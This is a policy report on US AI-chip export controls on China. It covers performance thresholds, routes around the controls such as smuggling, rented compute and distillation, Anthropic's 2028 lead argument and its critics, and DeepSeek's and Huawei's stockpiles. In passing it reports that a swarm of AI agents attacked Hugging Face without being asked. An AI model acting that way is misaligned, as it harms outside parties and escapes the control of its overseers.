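# US chip export controls on China: whether they can secure an AI lead before they are evaded, and what crisis could follow

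## What the United States restricts, and what a lead in AI is

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and much of the equipment used to make them, to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, runs the system. Its stated reasons are mainly military, but American officials have also treated the controls as a way to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. Chinese companies have kept some access by lawful and unlawful means, while China builds its own chip industry. Whether the controls can secure a lasting lead depends largely on how quickly China finds these other ways to get chips and how quickly the United States blocks them.

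### The chips and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training and using it consist mostly of multiplying and adding. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands at once. This type of chip began in video games, as The Straits Times recounts in *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about two thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second.

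One such chip is nowhere near enough to train a large model. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need roughly 4,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a US rule of January 2025 would have begun to control exports of the finished model. With 20,000 H100s, the run would take about ten weeks. Running a finished model takes far less work per answer, but the work recurs with every request, so a popular service also needs a great many chips. This processing capacity is usually called compute.

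Few companies can supply AI hardware. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market, and AMD is its main American rival. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes both companies' leading chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms build the chipmaking machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the ones that print the finest circuits.

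Further down the supply chain, more companies are involved. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build servers and sell them to data centres and cloud companies. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed servers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, and blamed the "very complicated" supply chain. A government can therefore restrict the making of new chips at a few points, but it has to watch a large and changing set of resellers to know where the finished chips go.

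### How a control works

An export control defines a class of goods and requires a licence to send them to certain places or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications under a standing policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial amounts to a ban for most applicants. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set this policy for most sales of advanced chips to China.

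Speed decides which chips fall into the class. BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers)

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. At 8 bits the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. A table in the National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure, and lists AMD's MI325X at 20,919 and Nvidia's later B200 at about 36,000.

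Researchers who count compute across many kinds of chip often use a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares a chip's 8-bit speed with that of one H100. A B200 is about 2.3 H100e. TPP and H100e usually agree, but they can differ because TPP uses a chip's highest score across all bit lengths. Nvidia's B300, which is especially fast at 4 bits, has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100 but only about 2.3 times its 8-bit speed. Neither scale measures memory. The H200 scores the same as the H100 on both, although it has more memory and faster access to it, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users.

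What the rules measure has mattered as much as where they set the limits. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it in China for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. By then, BIS had concluded that chips the 2022 rule didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as chips it did.

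The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test. It controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) reaches 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Sellers could still ship a band of weaker data-centre chips to China if they first notified the Bureau and it did not object. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside that band.

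TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over items made abroad using certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on them. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools. In 2022 BIS wrote two such rules, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and widened another for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. In October 2023 it added two Chinese groups that develop advanced chips to the list, 13 entities in all. From then on, a foreign chip factory needed an American licence to send them chips made to their own designs, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions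 on Advanced Chips*.

Since November 2023, firms headquartered in China and subsidiaries of Chinese parents have also needed a licence, wherever their offices or warehouses are. The same rule applies to firms with headquarters or parents in Macau or the other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo.

These rules formally cover every later resale of a chip, but American officers cannot seize a chip in China or inspect a data centre there without Beijing's consent, and reselling a smuggled chip inside China is legal under Chinese law. BIS can still punish the buyer from outside. Under a policy it announced with *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), if a government stalls an inspection for 60 days, the company concerned goes on a warning list, and a further 60-day process can move it to the Entity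 List. That is a serious threat to a large manufacturer but little threat to a trading company set up for a few shipments.

### The rules since 2022

The first limits came before the general rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed them to particular companies. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times) dates the restrictions on Nvidia's high-end chips to August 2022. The rules mostly tightened over the next two years, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them further into memory and chip-making tools.

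Policy then began to loosen as well as tighten. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule to regulate the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced models. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear during that period which parts were still valid.

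Exporters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China. Its first public answer, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), was that they did. Four months earlier, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had loosened the terms for direct sales to China.

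| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making tools bound for China |
| October 2023 | TPP and density thresholds replace the connection test; the rule extends to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on HBM and chip-making tools, with a longer reach over foreign-made goods |
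| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed denial for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips |
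| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms need a licence anywhere in the world |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned firms, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### The government's reasons

The US government says it is denying China a military input. The 2022 rule lists the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming among its concerns, along with mass surveillance and other human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security says AI on advanced chips helps China "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". A year later the Bureau put more weight on frontier AI models themselves, citing possible applications such as target recognition, battlefield awareness and cyber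 attacks.

Most of this concerns what the chips could do. The most specific evidence in the 2022 rule is about organisations that BIS had already listed, including four connected with Chinese supercomputers that it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. BIS justified extending controls from those cases to the whole country by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. It reasoned that if a seller cannot tell which customer serves the military, a control that depends on the seller knowing the end use will fail.

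Controls based on that argument also restrict companies that only want to run a chatbot. A member of Congress passed on one constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American firms left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had kept its controls as narrow as it could.

The controls also have a broader aim than the military one. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. BIS repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the October rules, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). If the only aim were to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, the United States could in principle still allow sales to civilian firms that it could verify. Keeping a general lead in AI requires limits on those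 firms too, because they train China's best models.

### Two measures of a lead

Sullivan's phrase doesn't specify how to measure a lead. The usual measure is the number of months between an American model first reaching some level on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. When that gap is a few months or less, the two countries are near parity. The alternative is a ratio of compute, such as the H100e in American hands divided by the H100e in Chinese hands.

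The January 2026 rule contains a rough version of the ratio. It caps a seller's shipments of a given chip to China at half the number that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. But the cap applies to each chip separately, and it does not count chips that China makes, rents or smuggles.

Under simple assumptions one measure converts into the other. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, both countries use equally good methods, and the leader can put R times as much compute into a run. The follower then trails by

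12 × log(R) ÷ log(g) months.

With g = 4 and R = 10, that is about 20 months. Now let the follower find or copy methods that need only 40 per cent as much compute for the same result. The effective ratio falls from 10 to 4 and the gap to 12 months, although nobody has moved a single chip. (These numbers are for illustration only.)

Real cases differ from the formula in other ways. A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can concentrate them on one model while the rival divides its stock among several laboratories and their customers. Chips that arrive this year also take time to affect a country's models. Test scores do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which may matter more than the scores if the copies are doing research or military work. A country can therefore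 be only a few months behind on test scores but have far less compute, and a policy that succeeds on one measure may look like a failure on the other.

### Ways round the controls

The simplest way around the controls is stockpiling, in which buyers legally order as much as they can before a rule takes effect. In 2022, BIS justified acting quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and hoard supercomputer parts. Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale to a third country, followed by diversion, which means sending the goods on to a buyer who is barred from having them.

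A company in China can rent a chip without importing it. For example, a data centre in Malaysia can buy the chip and let the company use it over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese firms can also buy any chips the United States does not control or agrees to license.

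Domestic production is slower, but once it works it is not subject to American licensing. In a partly domestic version, a Chinese company designs a chip and a foreign factory makes it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the gap measured in months without changing the compute ratio.

Judging how much any of these has weakened the controls requires four dates for each case: when the rule began, when evasion reached scale, when somebody detected it, and when the government closed the route. Where the evidence is an indictment or a press investigation, the date evasion reached scale is itself an allegation. Closing a route also does not remove the chips that already came through it. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the chips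 they already had. Chips that have reached China are even harder to recall, and they continue to train and run models for years after the route closes.

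## Anthropic's 2028 paper and the argument for locking in a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a prominent argument that the United States could secure a lasting lead by tightening its controls. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted at once, and warned that the opportunity might not last. Anthropic published the paper on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating the controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

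### The premises

Anthropic's first premise is that access to chips will decide who builds the best models. For more than a decade models have improved as developers used more compute, and a company also needs chips to serve its customers. Talent, data and better algorithms matter too, but Anthropic thinks they are of little use to a laboratory that is short of compute. It cites executives of leading Chinese laboratories who name the chip shortage as a main constraint and blame the export controls for it. It also cites a study's estimate that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

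If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a ratio of 11 equals a lead of about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range. The lead falls to about 13 months if Chinese laboratories need only 40 per cent as much compute for the same result.

Anthropic therefore has to explain why the gap in 2026 was so much smaller. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, but argues that they stay close by getting round the controls, using smuggled and rented American chips, distilling American models and using them as research tools. As evidence, it cites press reports, remarks by Chinese researchers and criminal charges, including US prosecutors' allegation that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

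Anthropic does not estimate how many months of progress China owes to the chips or to the copying, though the size of the lead it promises depends on this. If Chinese laboratories are close behind mainly because they have learned to use compute well, stricter enforcement would widen the gap by less than Anthropic hopes.

The paper's title refers to 2028 because Anthropic expects transformative AI by then, meaning systems so capable that it compares them to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such systems were likely if models kept improving with compute for only another year or two. The forecast extrapolates from past trends, and most of the 2028 paper's urgency depends on it.

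Finally, Anthropic argues that a lead gained by then would last. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As models take over more of AI research, the best ones will help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An advantage in chips would then grow into an advantage in methods and models.

This is the most speculative part of the case. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, the fundamental question in the American debate is whether AI self-improvement without human involvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Anthropic itself describes the rivalry as a contest without a finish line. If that is right, the United States would still have to defend in 2029 any lead it held in 2028, and "lock in" is too strong a phrase.

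### The first scenario and the policy demands

In Anthropic's first scenario, American officials have made smuggling and offshore access much harder by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, so China has nothing comparable to the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese AI companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies. (In the second scenario the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.)

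Cybersecurity is the clearest example of what the extra months could do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, only to selected partners. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. A one-year lead would give American defenders a year to make such repairs before Chinese hackers had a similar tool. But they would have to use the time well, and operators of power stations or hospitals may take much longer to update their software than browser makers do.

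To bring this scenario about, Anthropic asks American policymakers to:

- close the loopholes on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement;
- restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance with a law that makes clear it is illegal and by helping American laboratories to share information about it;
- promote American AI hardware and models abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

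The Bureau of Industry and Security has since met part of the first demand with its November 2026 rule on data centres that rent to Chinese-owned firms. Promoting American hardware abroad could make smuggling harder to police, because it would put more chips in more countries, where traders could divert them.

Anthropic would gain commercially from these measures because it competes with the laboratories it wants the government to restrict. Cheap models from the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

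That is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it does not make them wrong. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company was already asking for tighter chip controls in March 2025, when it disagreed with Microsoft and Nvidia about them. Nvidia's position suited its interest in selling chips. People with no models to sell have also complained about the loopholes. Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

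### How long the controls would have to hold

Chip controls probably cannot keep China short of compute forever. If transformative AI comes within a few years, the controls only have to work until then. If it comes after about 2035, China will have had time to build its own supply, and the controls will have given it a strong reason to do so.

Sceptics argue that the controls matter little whether AI arrives very soon or gradually. If it arrives very soon, governments and companies have already made most of the relevant decisions about chip factories, because a new factory takes years to build. If it arrives gradually, countries will benefit mainly by using it, and who makes or owns the chips will matter much less. Sceptics also expect people to smuggle chips for as long as it is profitable, so that a ban, like a tax, raises the price of chips in China without stopping the trade.

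Supporters of the controls reply that many plausible dates lie between these extremes, and that a high enough "tax" would still have a large effect. Sanctions have not stopped Russia from selling oil, but they have forced it to sell at a discount. Chips are also harder to replace than oil because so few companies make them. Even if two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies. A country that depends on foreign data centres can also lose access to them.

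Controls on chips affect China's AI models sooner than controls on chipmaking tools, which first have to hold back Chinese factories. As a rough estimate, a laboratory might need 6 to 12 months to buy and install new chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a chip control would take about one to two and a half years to affect China's models. China has been unable to buy the most advanced circuit-printing tools since 2019, and the effect on its chips was clear by about 2023. If those chips take another year or two to affect models, the total delay is five years or more.

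By this estimate, chip controls adopted in May 2026, when Anthropic published its paper, would begin to affect Chinese models between mid-2027 and late 2028. New limits on chipmaking tools would begin to affect them in about 2031. For anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028, smuggled and rented chips are therefore the main concern, while limits on tools matter mainly if it comes later.

Rhodium Group has estimated how the compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two US policies. Under the looser one, the United States channels Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, it enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

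| US policy | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030 the gap depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories increase their output. A strict American policy with fast Chinese growth leaves the same fivefold gap as a loose policy with slow growth. If the largest training runs again grow fourfold a year, a ratio of 12 corresponds to a lead of about 21 months, a ratio of 5 to about 14 months, and a ratio of 3 to between 9 and 10 months. These conversions probably overstate the American lead, because China can choose to concentrate the chips it has.

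### The case against relying on chip controls

Barath Harithas builds his argument on that last possibility in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips. But he thinks that China, whatever its national total, only has to give one laboratory enough chips for one very large training run to match the best American model. When he wrote, the largest American runs used about 100,000 GPUs. He thought China could already match that, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

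Harithas still sees a purpose in the controls. He expects a single leading model to need millions of GPUs by 2030, and doubts that China could get that many by combining smuggled chips, weaker legal ones and its own. So he expects the controls to do little at first and much more later. This is nearly the opposite of the view that they will work for some years and then fail as China builds its own supply. Which view is right depends on whether the largest training runs grow faster than China's stock of chips. The timing matters for Anthropic's plan because 2028 may come before the runs are too large for China to match.

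Anthropic partly answers this objection with its reasoning about algorithms. To stay at the front, a laboratory needs compute for the many experiments that come before a large training run, for the run itself, and for serving the finished model. A country that gives most of its chips to one laboratory has fewer left for everything else.

CSIS also published Harithas's warning that China has good reason to hide its progress, and that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years later. That delay is as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for, so American officials could believe they had such a lead when they did not.

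A different objection is that chips matter less than they used to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, calls the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. Chatham House gives three reasons:

- Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce.
- Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design as well as more computing power.
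- A country also gains from spreading AI through its economy quickly, which does not always require the largest models or the best chips.

Its main example of better design is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. In response, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that costs had already been falling across the field and that many people surprised by DeepSeek had missed the earlier steps. American laboratories can make the same savings and apply them to a larger stock of chips. Efficiency therefore closes the gap only if Chinese laboratories improve faster than American ones or copy American advances.

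The point about spreading AI is harder to answer, and Anthropic partly accepts it, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. The two organisations' proposals also overlap. Chatham House agrees that the controls limit China's compute, but wants governments to limit the use of advanced models and check cloud customers as well. Anthropic also wants to restrict access to American models and foreign data centres.

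Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, objects that controls help China build rivals to American chipmakers. As Rhodium Group describes his position, tighter controls would speed up China's move toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy more from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

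Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the controls. NDTV reported that China has also held back from buying H200s, even though Trump has been open to selling them, because it wants to develop its own industry. This weakens the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips, since Beijing is trying to avoid that dependence. The controls may still have sped up those programmes. Judging that would require estimating how many American chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how much less they would then have spent on Chinese ones.

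### What a lead is for

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI partly so that they can set the terms on which the world uses it. The companies with the best models have a large say in what safeguards those models have and what uses they refuse. Anthropic would rather have elected governments oversee those choices than the Chinese Communist Party, which it accuses of already using AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking. But having the most capable models would not give the United States this influence if other countries chose cheaper Chinese ones.

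Anthropic also expects a lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and thinks safety talks would go best while the United States is far ahead. But China may see little reason to accept an agreement that would fix it in second place. It may also see controls that Washington considers defensive as an attack, and respond by building up its own AI capabilities faster, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

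Amodei had earlier described export controls more modestly, as one of several measures that would keep options open while governments worked out what to do. In September 2026 he gave the lead a more specific purpose, to let the United States slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

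Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that limiting the pace worldwide would need Beijing's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling and remote access, and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

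Chinese critics found these aims contradictory. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, said Amodei accepted the need for cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead, according to Stan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

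The two aims fit together if the United States can risk slowing down only while China is unable to catch up. But a slowdown would use up the lead quickly. If American developers worked at half speed for two years while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States would lose 12 months of its lead, which is all of a 12-month lead or half of a 24-month one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary, paraphrases Amodei as writing that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead of that size, the same slowdown would leave the two countries level or put China in front.

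Slowing American development would erode the lead less if Chinese laboratories depend on American models, as Anthropic says, because slower American releases would give them less to copy. *America First*, an online essay, makes the openly speculative argument that American laboratories could therefore slow frontier development together and still keep their lead. It proposes testing this by measuring how much of each foreign release comes from what American models have already made public.

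Even a large lead over China would leave American companies racing one another. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to be the first to slow down, because it may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, but its competitors do not have to do the same. Amodei therefore wants rules that cover every leading American developer. KPBS reported that Trump responded to the September essay by calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His administration could tighten the controls and still refuse to use the lead to slow AI development, as Amodei wants.

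## DeepSeek and Huawei: chips and parts bought before the rules took effect

Two Chinese companies show how much stockpiling can achieve. DeepSeek, an AI laboratory, became famous for a model it trained on Nvidia chips that the United States had allowed into China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built most of its recent ones from stockpiled foreign parts.

### High-Flyer's A100s

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, has said that it had 100 GPUs that year and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best chip, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

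High-Flyer probably did not buy these chips to get ahead of an export control. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) dates the cluster's construction to 2021, the year before the first US limits. Liang has said he wanted to run larger experiments and find a way to describe the whole financial market. But the purchase had the same effect as deliberate stockpiling. When the United States restricted the A100 in 2022, about 10,000 of them were already running in China, and Liang could found DeepSeek the next year with a large supply of compute.

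### How the A800 and H800 passed the 2022 rule

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 per cent over the 2022 rule's limit of 4,800. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, the rule's other limit. The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could take the A100 outside the rule by slowing its connections slightly, without changing its calculating speed.

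US government sources told CSIS that they had expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip with a TPP of about 2,000, and Nvidia to need years to design anything better for China. But Nvidia builds spare parts and electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective areas after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, and sold them as A800s. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, needed minor redesign.

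Nvidia sold both chips legally in China until the United States tightened the rule. Its sales there exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, although that includes some chips with little use in AI. The two chips were close enough to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to The Information. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it took another ten months to ban the chips.

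### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the company's own tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this account of the training, which used 2,048 H800s:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
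| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

That comes to about 1,361 hours per chip, or eight weeks. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek said the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the cost of buying the cluster. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the H100's original price as $44,000, at which 2,048 chips would cost about $90 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put High-Flyer and DeepSeek's total spending on AI servers at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. That estimate relies on anonymous sources and includes chips that DeepSeek could only have obtained through smuggling.

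DeepSeek's engineers largely made up for the H800's slow connections, the one limitation the 2022 rule had imposed on the chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This saves a great deal of calculation but requires the chips to pass data to one another constantly, so slow connections would normally be a serious handicap. The engineers arranged the work so that the chips calculated while they exchanged data, and wrote some instructions at a lower level than Nvidia's standard software allows. They reported that calculation and data exchange overlapped almost completely.

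*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, compares the 2,048 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands in clusters at Google, Meta, Alibaba and other companies. The comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat better than it should, since those companies use their clusters for much more than one training run.

### Two readings of the same model

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Some thought DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the restrictions had spurred China to innovate by forcing its companies to use chips more efficiently.

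Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, agreed that the first version of the controls had failed but rejected the rest. Like Amodei, he noted that efficiency was already improving across the industry, about threefold a year, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before any controls existed. He also said Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so chips kept out of China mostly went to American companies. He suggested that China might have been ahead by then without the controls, which is possible but hard to test.

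Allen thought DeepSeek's success came from chips sold before October 2023 and was therefore weak evidence about the stricter rule that followed. The dates support him. If a chip control takes one to two and a half years to affect models, the October 2023 rule would have begun to affect them between late 2024 and spring 2026, and V3 appeared at the very start of that period. Liang Wenfeng also said in July 2024 that his company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had more likely run out of compute.

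However, the argument that the controls needed more time cannot hold indefinitely, and by late 2026 the stricter rule was three years old. Chinese laboratories had also obtained other chips in the meantime, some by smuggling or renting, so their progress does not reliably show what they could do with an ageing stock alone.

### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei needs two scarce parts for its Ascend AI chips. One is the die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a packaging plant mounts beside the dies.

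The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei allegedly got round this by buying about $500 million worth of wafers, the discs that dies are cut from, through another Chinese company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the total at 2.9 million dies, while government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million. Physical evidence supports the basic claim. According to SemiAnalysis, every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained had TSMC dies inside.

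TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, as Blablová and Rahman note, and maintains that it complied with all the rules. Press reports date the halt to October 2024. Strictly speaking, the supply through Sophgo was evasion of a rule already in force, but it also produced a stockpile because Huawei received enough dies to last well beyond the end of the supply.

Huawei's HBM purchases were mostly ordinary stockpiling, and the United States gave ample warning of the ban. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported the plan for a countrywide ban. BIS announced it on 2 December and gave sellers until 31 December to comply fully. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that last month alone. The paper estimates that China acquired 13 million foreign stacks in all, 11.4 million of them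 directly from Samsung.

### Which stock would run out first

The 910B has one die and four 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. The 910C has two dies and eight stacks. Either way, each die needs four stacks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the memory and that one package in five fails during assembly. If Huawei had made only 910Cs, the stocks would have supplied:

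| Stock | Amount | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs if one package in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| HBM, if Huawei received all of it | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
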